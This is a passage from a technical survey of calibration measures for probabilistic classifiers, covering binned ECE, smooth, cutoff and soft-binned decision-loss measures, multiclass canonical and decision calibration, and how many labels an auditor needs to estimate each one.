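With too many bins, sampling noise looks like miscalibration. Chatterjee and Barber calculate the effect for a calibrated advisor whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K equal-width bins and n labels, where n is much larger than K, the estimated squared error averages about K/(6n), although the true value is 0. Ten bins and 1,000 labels give 0.0017, whose square root is about 0.04. If the auditor adds bins as the sample grows, keeping about 20 cases in each, the estimate stays near 1/120, whose square root is about 0.09.

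With too few bins, overestimates and underestimates cancel within each bin. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and the true frequency is 0.2 above the forecast in one narrow band, 0.2 below it in the next, and so on. The squared ECE is 0.04, but with 1,000 pairs of bands, any division into ten bins gives at most 0.0004, a hundredth of the true value.

Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, a measure that doesn't use bins. The auditor sorts the cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's miss (y − p) by the next case's miss, and averages the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same stated probability but independent outcomes, so chance misses average out while a shared bias remains. On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap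 between true frequency and forecast.

In tests on four sentiment classifiers, with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, rankECE came much closer overall to a reference value than the binned estimates did for all four. The reference value was itself a binned estimate, computed from 50,000 reviews and corrected for bias. Estimates using bins of 20 cases stayed too high, while those using ten bins worked well for only two of the four classifiers.

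But rankECE is still noisy. For a calibrated advisor with forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of rankECE at 10,000 labels is about 0.0018, the square of 0.043. An auditor with that sample could not reliably distinguish a typical error of four percentage points from no error.

### Distance from calibration and smooth calibration error

Another problem with the ECE is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change it completely. The medical advisor's probabilities for condition A are right on average only because two forecasts with opposite errors share each value. Suppose an update shifts every stated probability of A by 0.001, so that the pairs separate:

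| Stated probability of A | .199 | .201 | .299 | .301 | .499 | .501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency of A | .4 | 0 | .5 | .1 | .7 | .3 |

The ECE for A jumps from 0 to 0.201.

Distance from calibration does not jump in this way. It is the smallest average change to the stated probabilities that would make the advisor perfectly calibrated. After the update it is at most 0.001, because undoing the update is enough. The smooth calibration error is a close relative:

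smooth calibration error = the largest value of E w(p)(y − p)

Here w can be any weighting of the stated probabilities whose value and slope both stay between −1 and 1. Such a weighting gives 0.499 and 0.501 almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel, and the updated advisor has a smooth calibration error of only 0.0002.

Both measures are testable. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that computes the smooth calibration error of n cases in time proportional to n log² n. An auditor can use it to tell a calibrated advisor from one at least ε away from calibration. This takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², which is the best possible rate. The paper also proves that the same task with common binned versions of the ECE takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 labels. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 labels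 instead of 10,000.

A small distance from calibration guarantees little to a user who takes the forecast at face value. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75% of cases. The advisor states 0.75 − ε when the event will happen and 0.75 + ε when it will not, for some tiny ε. Always stating 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, so the advisor's distance from calibration is at most ε.

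Suppose that acting needlessly has a loss of 0.75 and failing to act when the event happens a loss of 0.25. The best response is to act when the predicted probability is 0.75 or above, so the user acts exactly when the event does not happen. The average loss is 1/4 × 0.75 + 3/4 × 0.25 = 3/8. A user who acted only when the prediction was the lower of the two values would lose nothing.

Users can partly protect themselves by not responding to such fine differences. Bairaktari and colleagues report that, with a suitable response, the regret is at most of the order of the square root of the smooth calibration error. No response achieves a better rate in general. An advisor that states 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, for an event that happens half the time in either case, has a smooth calibration error of 0.01. So does an advisor that always states 0.4 for an event that happens 39% of the time.

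A user gains 1 for correctly predicting the event and 0.9 for correctly predicting its absence. When the forecast is 0.4, this user should predict the event if the forecast comes from the first advisor and its absence if it comes from the second. The user sees the same forecast in both cases, so any fixed response to it has a regret of at least 0.025 per case with one of the advisors. In a version of this example where the smooth calibration error is a hundred times smaller, the regret is only ten times smaller.

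### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure based on how people often use risk scores. A doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% mark that triggers treatment. Their measure therefore adds up errors over ranges of stated probabilities:

cutoff calibration error = the largest value of | E (y − p) · 1[p is in I] | over all intervals I

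The factor 1[p is in I] is 1 for cases whose stated probability lies in the interval and 0 for the rest. The measure is thus the largest surplus or shortfall of events in any interval, as a share of all cases.

A user's regret against monotone rules is provably at most twice the cutoff calibration error. With two actions, a monotone rule acts on every forecast above a cutoff or on every forecast below a cutoff. In the 0.75 example, the cutoff calibration error is just over 3/16, so the bound is just over the actual regret of 3/8.

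The guarantee covers only monotone rules, as the updated medical advisor shows. Its cutoff calibration error for A is 0.201/6 = 0.034, because the errors of neighbouring values cancel in any longer interval. A user with a loss of 0.3 for acting needlessly and 0.7 for missing a case of A acts when the stated probability is 0.3 or above, and loses 0.200 per patient. The best monotone rule acts from 0.299 upward and loses 0.167, so the regret against monotone rules is 0.033, within the bound. But a rule that also acted at 0.199 and skipped 0.301 would lose only 0.117, so the regret against all rules is 0.083, more than twice the cutoff calibration error.

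To estimate the measure, the auditor finds the interval with the largest surplus or shortfall in the sample. For any population, the estimate is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true value with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence this margin is about 22.4/√n, which is 0.22 for 10,000 labels. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about five million labels. Actual errors are much smaller. In simulations by Bairaktari and colleagues, estimates from 1,000 labels had a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016, which suggests about 0.005 at 10,000 labels.

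### Calibration decision loss and its soft-binned version

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest regret that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can have against any rule. It lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. It gives users the broadest protection, but it is no easier to estimate than the ECE. In the example with forecasts between 1/3 and 2/3, the CDL is 0 for the population but at least 1/9 for every sample.

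Bairaktari and colleagues make it testable by having the user round the forecast. Their soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL) starts by rounding each p randomly up or down to a multiple of 1/m, with odds that leave its average unchanged. Let πⱼ be the share of cases rounded to j/m, and qⱼ the true frequency of the event among them. Then

SCDLₘ = the largest value over i of Σ_{j≤i} πⱼ (qⱼ − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j>i} πⱼ (i/m − qⱼ)₊

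where x₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each i corresponds to users whose threshold for acting lies between i/m and (i + 1)/m. The first sum covers rounded forecasts that are below the threshold although the true frequency is above it, and the second covers the reverse. The formula ignores gaps that rounding alone could cause. A finer grid reduces the rounding error 1/m but can only raise SCDLₘ as m doubles, so the final measure balances the two:

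SCDL = the smallest value of max(SCDLₘ, 1/m) over m = 2, 4, 8, …

A user who rounds forecasts to the matching grid and then chooses the best response has regret of at most 4 × SCDL against every rule that uses the rounded forecast. For the updated medical advisor, SCDL is about 0.016 with a grid of 1/64.

Rounding also makes the ordinary ECE usable, but with a larger error. With 100 levels and a million labels, the rounding error is about 1/100 and the sampling noise is about √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01. If these two errors are kept balanced as the sample grows, accuracy improves only with the cube root of the number of labels.

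SCDL needs fewer labels because most of the noise cannot change a decision. With 10,000 labels for a calibrated advisor, 100 at each of 100 levels, the observed frequency at a level near 0.5 is off by about 0.05. For a user whose threshold is near 0.5, this error can change a decision only at the ten or so levels within 0.05 of the threshold. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no measure with this kind of guarantee can have a better rate.

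### Restrict the rules or round the forecast

Rossellini and colleagues compare users only with monotone rules because they consider other rules unrealistic. They point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. A rule chosen freely in hindsight may be just as odd, especially when forecasts vary continuously. They suggest that if the true frequency falls as the forecast rises, correcting this may be a job for whoever builds the underlying model.

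Bairaktari and colleagues object that restricting the rules amounts to an assumption about the advisor's errors that users cannot easily verify. They see low regret as the goal and the best response as only one method of reaching it. Rounding changes the method, which the user controls entirely. The cutoff calibration error also does not bound the regret against all rules at the same rate. They show, with a proof that ChatGPT Pro discovered, that the error would have to be raised to a power of 2/3 or less, which slows estimation to the cube-root rate at best.

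Their further claim that monotone rules overlook systematic over- or underconfidence is too strong, because monotone rules can correct some cases of it. For example, if an advisor states 0.9 where the true frequency is 0.7 and 0.1 where it is 0.3, equally often, the correction is monotone and the cutoff calibration error is 0.1. The errors that monotone rules cannot fix are those that put forecasts in the wrong order, such as 0.499 and 0.501 in the updated medical advisor.

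Rounding also narrows the comparison, because it excludes rules that use the discarded digits. In the 0.75 example, a user who rounds to two decimals always sees 0.75 and loses 3/16 per case, half the original loss. The user has no regret against any rule based only on the rounded value, but a rule that used the extra digits would lose nothing. With the updated medical advisor, rounding to two decimals gives a loss of 0.167, the same as the best monotone rule.

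The choice therefore depends on what the user can do. A program can round every forecast before acting on it, while a clinic with an established risk threshold may be willing only to move that threshold.

In 2025, Gopalan and colleagues worked out how the number of labels needed depends on how hard the allowed rules are to learn. They measured this difficulty by the rules' VC dimension d, the largest number of forecast values on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of acting and not acting. About d/ε² labels are enough to estimate the largest regret to within ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Even telling a perfectly calibrated advisor from a bad one requires a number of labels that grows at least as fast as √d.

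If all rules are allowed, d is infinite. For rules that act above a cutoff, d = 1. Rules that act on up to r separate ranges of forecasts are a compromise, with d = 2r. The best rule for the updated medical advisor acts on three ranges, so including such rules multiplies the bound on the number of labels by about six compared with allowing only cutoff rules.

No finite sample is enough even for rules that change only gradually with the forecast. Such a rule can cross a user's threshold any number of times with tiny movements, and so produce any pattern of actions.

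### How the measures performed in simulations

Both papers used the same simulated task. Each case has a feature x between 0 and 1, and the event's probability is α(1 − 2x)² + (1 − α)x, a mix of a U-shaped curve and a straight line. The advisor is a logistic regression fitted to 500 cases. It cannot fit the U-shaped curve, so its fit worsens as α grows. The user acts when the forecast is 0.35 or higher.

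Rossellini and colleagues ran the task 100 times with random values of α. Low ECE and low cutoff calibration error were associated with low regret, while distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship to regret. The researchers calculated all three measures from the known true probabilities, so the result concerns how actionable the measures are, not how well an auditor could estimate them.

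Bairaktari and colleagues used 200 random values of α. For the original advisor, the ECE, the cutoff calibration error and SCDL all correlated closely with regret, but the smooth calibration error did not. They then replaced every forecast p with 1 − p. The cutoff calibration error still bounded the regret but no longer correlated with it. They attribute the loss of correlation to the best rule no longer being monotone. SCDL correlated moderately with regret, and the ECE correlated highly.

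This supports SCDL less strongly than its theory, because an advisor with reversed forecasts is artificial and the ordinary ECE tracked regret better. But the test put SCDL at a disadvantage, because the simulated user acted on unrounded forecasts, which the guarantee does not cover.

SCDL also had the smallest standard deviation in three of the four settings with reported estimates from 1,000 labels. At α = 0.5, for example, it was 0.036 ± 0.006, compared with 0.068 ± 0.016 for the cutoff calibration error and 0.117 ± 0.015 for a ten-bin ECE. But SCDL values are also smaller, and the ten-bin ECE varied least relative to its size in this setting.

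### From rates to labels

The table gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate each measure to within 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It applies to a single yes-or-no probability. Checking a whole forecast over many classes can take far more labels.

| Measure | What it guarantees | Estimation error shrinks as | Labels for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | regret against any rule is at most 2 × ECE | no guaranteed rate | no number is enough |
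| CDL | regret against any rule is at most CDL | no guaranteed rate | no number is enough |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | regret is of the order of the square root, with a suitable response | 1/√n | 10,000 |
| Cutoff calibration error | regret against monotone rules is at most twice the error | 1/√n | 10,000 |
| ECE of rounded forecasts | regret against any rule on the rounded forecast is at most 2 × ECE | 1/∛n | 1,000,000 |
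| SCDL | regret against any rule on the rounded forecast is at most 4 × SCDL | 1/√n | 10,000 |

Calibration measures estimated to the same accuracy can guarantee different limits on regret. To limit regret to 0.01 using the cutoff calibration error, that error must be at most 0.005, and estimating it that finely takes about 40,000 labels. SCDL would have to be at most 0.0025, which takes about 160,000 labels, and the smooth calibration error would have to be about 0.0001, which takes about 100 million.

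### What isotonic regression and Platt scaling guarantee

If the measured error is too large, the usual repair is to fit a curve that converts the advisor's probabilities into better ones. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error, by merging neighbouring values whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. Given enough labels, it would merge the updated medical advisor's six values for A back into 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. This restores calibration but cannot recover the true frequencies behind the six values, because those frequencies do not rise with the forecast.

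Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression controls the cutoff calibration error for every population. With n labels, the error after this repair is at most about 35/√n at 95% confidence. This bound is loose, at 0.35 with 10,000 labels and 0.035 with a million. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the same repaired forecast serves every user about as well as the best increasing adjustment for that user's own losses. They prove similar guarantees for binning with equal numbers of cases per bin.

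Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve with two parameters, has no such guarantee because the true relationship may have another shape. Rossellini and colleagues construct an advisor with four possible forecasts (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) whose distance from calibration stays above zero after Platt scaling, even with unlimited data. Its ECE and cutoff calibration error therefore stay above zero too. They also describe a modified version of Platt scaling whose cutoff calibration error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

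### Choosing a measure

1. Count the distinct probabilities that the advisor states. If there are only a few, and each has at least a couple of hundred labels, estimate the ECE directly.

2. If the advisor states many different values, find out how the user acts on them. For a user who acts above a threshold and would at most move it, measure the cutoff calibration error and double it to bound the regret. Utility calibration extends this approach to users with a known utility.

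3. If a program acts on the forecasts and can round them first, use SCDL and write the rounding into the specification. Without the rounding, the guarantee does not apply.

4. If the aim is only to detect changes between versions of an advisor, use the smooth calibration error. It is quick to compute and does not jump when forecasts shift slightly, but it should not serve as evidence that decisions are safe.

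5. If a contract requires the ECE, fix the bins before looking at the labels, and report the result for other numbers of bins as well. Then replace the real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the stated probabilities and repeat the calculation many times. This shows how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated advisor would have with the same sample and bins.

6. Set the largest acceptable error before the audit, and keep the audit labels separate from those used to train or repair the advisor. Rossellini and colleagues accept an advisor only if its measured error plus the margin for sampling error is below the limit. With a limit of 0.05 on the cutoff calibration error and their proven margin at 95% confidence, this takes more than 200,000 audit labels even if the measured error is zero. An auditor with fewer labels can use a margin based on simulation, but should state that it is an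 approximation.

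## When every user must be able to trust the whole forecast

Checks on a single probability are enough only if everyone who relies on the advisor acts on that probability. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* gives the example of a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4 using tissue images. The forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) have the same top answer with the same probability, but the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second. A doctor considering aggressive therapy needs that difference to be real. Other doctors will add or compare other probabilities, and the model's maker can't list all these uses in advance.

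### What canonical calibration guarantees

An advisor has canonical calibration, also known as distribution calibration, if for every forecast q that it gives,

P(y = j | f = q) = qⱼ for every class j

So among all images with the forecast (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), the four grades occur in exactly those proportions.

Such an advisor gives every user accurate loss estimation and no regret, and the proof is short. Take any cost table ℓ and any rule r that picks an action from the forecast alone. Every case with forecast q then gets the same action, r(q), and the average actual loss in these cases is

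Σⱼ P(y = j | f = q) · ℓ(j, r(q)) = Σⱼ qⱼ · ℓ(j, r(q))

The right side is the loss that the user computes from the forecast. So for any rule based on the forecast, the computed and actual losses agree for every forecast, and therefore on average. Since the best response has the lowest computed loss, no other such rule can have a lower actual loss.

The proof assumes that losses depend only on the action and the outcome. Suppose a drug does more harm to older patients with condition B. If the patients with B are older than the others with the same forecast, the doctor will underestimate the harm, even though the forecast is calibrated.

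Zhao and colleagues also prove the converse, that the advisor has canonical calibration if computed and actual losses agree for every cost table and every rule. Suppose a rule has a separate action for each forecast. For any forecast q and class j, take a cost table that assigns a loss of 1 when the user takes the action for q and the true class is j, and 0 otherwise. The computed loss is the share of cases with forecast q times qⱼ, and the actual loss is the same share times the true frequency of j in those cases, so the two agree only if qⱼ equals that frequency. This argument uses as many actions as there are forecasts, far more than most users have.

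### The size of the medical advisor's error

The hypothetical medical advisor for conditions A, B and C passes the top-label and classwise checks, but each of its six forecasts is off by 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C.

The size of this error depends on the formula used to measure it. The absolute errors sum to 0.4, the Euclidean length of the error is √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.283, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum, is 0.2. Gopalan and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the sum, *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* uses the Euclidean length, and the experiments in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* use the total variation distance. A limit of 0.25 would fail this advisor on the first two measures and pass it on the third, so a contract has to name the formula.

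The total variation distance is the easiest to relate to decisions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user can misjudge an action's expected payoff by at most this distance. The drug's payoffs run from −1 to 1, which doubles the limit to 0.4. On every forecast from the medical advisor, the computed and actual gains from treating differ by this full amount.

### Counting the forecasts

The direct way to check canonical calibration is to round the forecasts, group the cases that have the same rounded forecast, and compare the outcome frequencies in each group with that forecast. The table shows the number of possible forecasts when every probability is a multiple of 0.1, with 185 labels allotted to each forecast. That is enough to estimate one frequency to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

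| Classes | Possible forecasts | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 12,210 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 185,185 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 17.1 million |

These totals apply when every forecast comes up equally often. Real advisors give some forecasts much more often than others, and collecting enough cases of the rare ones takes far longer.

With more classes, steps of 0.1 also become too coarse. For example, no forecast in steps of 0.1 is close to one that gives 1% to each of 100 classes. The steps therefore have to shrink as the number of classes grows, which makes the number of possible forecasts grow exponentially. With 20 classes and steps of 0.05, there are about 69 billion possible forecasts.

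### Why no cleverer test removes the cost

An auditor might hope to skip the estimates and only tell a perfect advisor from a very bad one. For a single probability, testing the distance from calibration is cheap. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this no longer holds with many classes. Suppose an auditor accepts every perfectly calibrated advisor with probability at least 2/3, and rejects every advisor at a distance of α or more with probability at least 2/3. For large enough k, the number of labelled cases must then be at least

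(c/α)^((k−1)/2)

where c is a positive constant.

The proof compares two advisors that choose their forecasts at random from a large collection in which any two forecasts are clearly different. The size of such a collection can grow exponentially with k. The first advisor is perfectly calibrated because outcomes follow its stated probabilities. For the second, one outcome is drawn for each forecast using the stated probabilities, and that same outcome then follows every time the forecast is given, so each of the second advisor's forecasts is badly wrong.

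Until some forecast appears twice, the two advisors produce exactly the same kind of data. By the birthday paradox, the number of cases before the first repeat is roughly the square root of the number of forecasts in the collection. With the 92,378 forecasts in tenths for 10 classes, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% after about 358 cases. With the 69 billion forecasts for 20 classes, it takes about 309,000.

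A similar pair of advisors makes estimates of the ECE unreliable when each forecast is a single probability, but that pair relies on tiny differences between forecasts, which rounding removes. Here the forecasts are already far apart, so rounding doesn't help. Smoothing doesn't help either, because the same lower bound holds for the smooth calibration error if its weighting can be any gradually varying function of the whole forecast.

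The bound holds regardless of computing time. It also holds when α is a fixed constant, so it does not come from a demand for precision. Extra unlabelled cases can reduce the labelling, because an auditor could search them for repeated forecasts and label only those, but the search would still need exponentially many cases.

However, this is a worst-case bound. It applies to an auditor who knows nothing about the advisor beforehand and sees only randomly drawn forecasts and their outcomes. The theorem leaves c and the minimum k unspecified, so it gives no figure for an advisor with five or ten classes. It also requires an advisor that can give an enormous number of different forecasts, with errors that follow no pattern from one forecast to the next.

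### Assuming that errors change gradually

An auditor can pool similar forecasts if their errors are similar. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a test on this assumption in *T-Cal*. For a forecast that gives class j probability fⱼ, the miss mⱼ is 1 − fⱼ if class j occurs and −fⱼ if it does not. The test divides the space of forecasts into cells, averages the vectors of misses in each cell and squares the length of the average. It then subtracts the amount that chance alone would contribute, adds the results across cells, and repeats the calculation for several cell sizes. The test rejects calibration if any total is larger than a calibrated advisor would plausibly produce.

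The smallest error that the test can reliably detect with n labels is of the order of

n^(−2s/(4s + k − 1))

where s measures how smoothly the error varies with the forecast. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can achieve a better rate. At s = 1, the error may change at most in proportion to the change in the forecast. Ignoring constants, detecting an error of 0.1 then takes 1,000 labels for 3 classes, 10,000 for 5 and about 3.2 million for 10. Greater smoothness helps a great deal, since at s = 2 the figure for 10 classes is about 18,000. But the number of labels still grows exponentially with the number of classes, and an auditor can rarely verify s.

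A rejection from the test deserves more trust than a pass. The limit on false alarms holds without the smoothness assumption, so a rejection is sound evidence of miscalibration. A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration, and it is even weaker support for calibration if the errors may be irregular.

In their experiments on image classifiers, Lee and colleagues tested only the probability of the top answer, which reduces the problem to two classes. Even then, the test and the usual binned ECE gave conflicting results. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-19 classifier passed the test after isotonic regression with an ECE of 1.13%, while DenseNet 121 failed after histogram binning with a lower ECE of 0.97%.

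Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate the canonical error itself by giving nearby forecasts more weight than distant ones. They report that the estimation error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of labels. The lower bound implies that this rate cannot hold with the same moderate constants for every population. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* lists this estimator among methods that rely on smoothness and need exponentially more labels as the number of classes grows.

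### Kernel tests

A kernel test avoids estimating the true frequencies at all. It takes two cases, with forecasts f and f′ and misses m and m′, and asks whether similar forecasts tend to miss in the same direction:

(kernel calibration error)² = E K(f, f′) · Σⱼ mⱼ m′ⱼ

The kernel K is a similarity score, for example exp(−distance/width), which is 1 for identical forecasts and falls toward 0 as they move apart. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* proves that for a broad group of kernels, including this one, the error is zero exactly when the advisor is canonically calibrated. The auditor can average over all pairs of cases, or only over pairs that have no case in common to save computing time.

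The paper tested the method on three simulated advisors, with 10 classes and only 250 labels. The first advisor was calibrated. For the second, half the outcomes followed the forecast and the other half were always class 1. For the third, every class was equally likely, whatever the forecast. The best kernel tests rejected the calibrated advisor about as often as intended and readily detected miscalibration in the other two. A test based on the ordinary ECE rejected the calibrated advisor too often. Kernel tests whose false-alarm limit holds exactly for every sample size had little power to detect miscalibration.

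This success with 250 labels doesn't contradict the exponential bound, because both faulty advisors had simple errors that similar forecasts shared. The proof of the bound uses patternless errors, for which the kernel calibration error is above zero but too small to detect.

The value of the error is also hard to interpret. For the medical advisor, it is 0.057 with a kernel width of 0.4 and 0.099 with a width of 0.1, although the advisor is the same and each forecast is off by 0.283. The drug user cannot work out from either number how far to discount the computed gain. A kernel test is therefore useful for rejecting an advisor, but a low value is a poor basis for a promise to users. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) offers a simpler version whose estimators need less computation and which also applies to predictions other than classes.

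### Ignoring rare forecasts

Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, keep the cells but change how their errors add up. For each cell v and class j, they take the gap between the average forecast and the true frequency and multiply it by the share of cases in the cell. Call the result e(v, j). Their error measure is

(Σ e(v, j)^p)^(1/p), summed over all cells and classes

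With p = 1, this is the usual ECE for whole forecasts. As p grows, large terms count for more, and at p = ∞ only the largest one counts.

For every p above 1, Bairaktari and Nguyen can repair any given advisor with a number of labels that does not grow exponentially with k. Among cells that hold a substantial share of the cases, their method finds one whose probability for some class is clearly wrong. It replaces that probability with the observed frequency and adjusts the forecast so that its probabilities sum to 1 again. If the new forecast lands in the same cell as another, the method merges the two groups. The squared error of the forecasts rises by at most a small amount, so the repair does not achieve calibration by making the advisor uninformative.

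Reaching an error of ε takes 1/ε² labels at p = ∞ and 4/ε⁴ at p = 2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 and 40,000 labels. The exponent of 1/ε grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The saving comes from leaving rare forecasts unchecked. A cell that holds less than a fraction ε of the cases can't have an error above ε, however wrong its forecast is. Suppose an advisor uses all 92,378 forecasts in tenths equally often and every one is completely wrong. Its error is still at most about 0.00001 at p = ∞ and at most 0.005 at p = 2. A user who takes the same action on thousands of these forecasts can be badly misled, because the errors add up.

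The medical advisor shows the same effect on a small scale. Its error is 0.4 at p = 1, 0.115 at p = 2 and 0.033 at p = ∞, so it would meet a limit of 0.05 only at p = ∞. A guarantee at p = ∞ suits an advisor that gives a few forecasts most of the time, and users who can treat the rest with caution.

### Guarantees for sets of classes

Gopalan and colleagues designed projected smooth calibration for questions like the photo service's "cat or dog", and it covers all 2ᵏ sets of classes together. Its error is

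the largest value of E Σⱼ wⱼ(f) · mⱼ, where wⱼ(f) = φⱼ(aⱼ · f)

Each aⱼ is a list of k numbers between −1 and 1, and aⱼ · f is the sum of the forecast probabilities weighted by those numbers. Each φⱼ is a function whose value and slope stay between −1 and 1. The weighting for a class can therefore depend on the forecast only through one such sum, and it can change only gradually as that sum changes.

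For a set T of classes, let every aⱼ be 1 for the classes in T and 0 for the others, so that aⱼ · f is the stated probability of T. Use the same φ for every class in T and a weight of 0 for the rest. The expression then becomes the smooth calibration error of the yes-or-no event "the outcome is in T". A small projected error therefore limits the smooth calibration error for every set, including sets not chosen in advance, so the stated probability of each set is close to some perfectly calibrated probability for that set. But those calibrated probabilities may not fit together into one forecast, so this guarantee is weaker than being close to canonical calibration.

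Checking sets alone would not be enough for the drug user. With three conditions, every set contains one condition, two conditions, all three, or none. The medical advisor is calibrated for each condition, so it is also calibrated for every set, yet it still misleads the user. The projected error detects the problem because the numbers in aⱼ can be negative. With the probability of A minus the probability of B as the weighted sum, the projected error is at least 0.027.

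An auditor can check projected smooth calibration to within a tolerance α using k^O(1/α) labels and steps, where k is the number of classes and O(1/α) means at most a constant times 1/α. For a fixed tolerance, this is polynomial in k. The method replaces each φⱼ with a polynomial whose degree is proportional to 1/α, and uses a kernel to search these polynomials without listing their terms. If the forecasts fail the check, the method produces a weighting that exposes the error, which the auditor can use to correct the forecasts without increasing their squared error.

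A polynomial number of labels can still be very large. If the hidden constant is 1, ten classes and a tolerance of 0.1 give 10¹⁰ labels, and halving the tolerance gives 10²⁰. The photo service's classifier gives "cat or dog" a probability of 80% when the true frequency is 60%, but its smooth calibration error for that question is only 0.02. Ruling out this error requires a tolerance below 0.02, and so an exponent of more than 50 under the same assumption. Far fewer labels are needed if users only ask about small sets, on the order of k · m^O(1/α) for sets of at most m classes.

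Better algorithms may reduce the exponent, but they can't stop it from growing. Gopalan and colleagues show that no algorithm has a running time polynomial in both k and 1/α if a standard conjecture about random systems of logical equations is true. This bound concerns computing time, unlike the bound for canonical calibration. If φⱼ is restricted to S-shaped curves, the exponent falls to the order of log(1/α), but the guarantee for sets no longer holds. Allowing sharp cut-offs instead of gradual weightings makes the audit computationally hard even at a fixed tolerance, which affects the guarantees for users with two actions.

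A provider who knows the question in advance can also calibrate the answer and leave out the forecast. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (Finocchiaro, 2026) studies this approach for answers such as the most likely class or a ranking of classes. The complexity then depends on the answer rather than the number of classes, but users with other questions get no guarantee.

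### When the full guarantee is realistic

Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed to certify canonical calibration grows in proportion to the number of distinct forecasts. If the advisor gives only a few distinct forecasts, the number of classes matters much less. By Hoeffding's inequality, 329 labels for each of the medical advisor's six forecasts, about 2,000 in all, are enough to estimate all 18 frequencies to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That would reveal errors of 0.2. For an advisor with 10 classes and 20 distinct forecasts, the same precision takes 450 labels per forecast, or 9,000 in total.

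With three classes, verifying the guarantee is feasible even for an advisor that uses all 66 forecasts with probabilities in tenths, and takes about 30,000 labels if the forecasts are equally common. With ten classes and unrestricted forecasts, verification is impractical for most auditors.

A provider can also limit the number of forecasts deliberately, by grouping similar ones and replacing the forecasts in each group with the frequencies observed in it. Suppose the medical advisor's provider groups the forecasts by their top answer. The three new forecasts, (.5, .25, .25), (.25, .5, .25) and (.25, .25, .5), have canonical calibration. The drug user now treats on the first, doesn't treat on the second and is indifferent on the third. The computed and actual gains are both 0.25/3 = 0.083 per case, whereas the actual gain was 0.033 before.

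Grouping hides differences that a user could have exploited. If the provider corrected each of the six forecasts separately, the drug user would gain 0.20 per case. The provider should therefore keep as many distinct forecasts as the labels can support, and choose the grouping before collecting the labels for the audit.

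## When the user chooses among a few actions but the costs are unknown

With many classes, nobody can collect enough labels to check canonical calibration. A provider can avoid the problem by giving fewer distinct forecasts, but this hides differences that some users need. It can instead limit which users the guarantee protects. For example, a clinic that can only treat, wait or refer isn't harmed by forecast errors that average out over the patients for whom it takes the same action. The provider needs to know how many actions the clinic has, but not what each outcome costs the clinic.

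### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee. An advisor has decision calibration for a family of cost tables if

E Σⱼ fⱼ · ℓ(j, r(f)) = E ℓ(y, r(f))

for every table ℓ in the family and every rule r that is the best response for some table in the family with the same set of actions. Users can therefore correctly compute their average loss from their own best response, and also the loss they would have if they acted on another user's costs. Agreement on both rules out regret against the other users' rules. The provider chooses the family and publishes it, and each user checks whether their own table belongs to it.

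Changing the family recovers three of the older guarantees. Zhao and colleagues prove that each row of this table is an exact equivalence:

| Family of cost tables | Equivalent guarantee |
|---|---|
| Give an answer or abstain, at any price for abstaining | Confidence calibration |
| Raise an alarm for one class, dismiss the case or refer it, for any class and any losses | Classwise calibration |
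| All tables, with any number of actions | Canonical calibration |

Canonical calibration is expensive because it protects even users with a separate action for every forecast, for whom errors on different forecasts can't cancel.

### The test for K actions

Zhao and colleagues propose the family of all cost tables with K actions, whatever the losses. The family is infinite, but an auditor does not have to check each table.

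With mⱼ again standing for the miss for class j (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus fⱼ), any rule r and table ℓ satisfy

actual loss − computed loss = Σₐ Σⱼ ℓ(j, a) · Bₐⱼ, where Bₐⱼ = E mⱼ · 1[r(f) = a]

For each action a, the k numbers Bₐⱼ form a vector Bₐ, which is the average miss over the cases where the rule chooses a, multiplied by the share of such cases. The table gives each action a list of k losses, and only these lists affect the gap. If each list has Euclidean length at most 1, the gap is largest when each action's list points in the same direction as its Bₐ, and it then equals the sum of the lengths of the vectors Bₐ. The calculation therefore no longer involves the worst table, only the rule.

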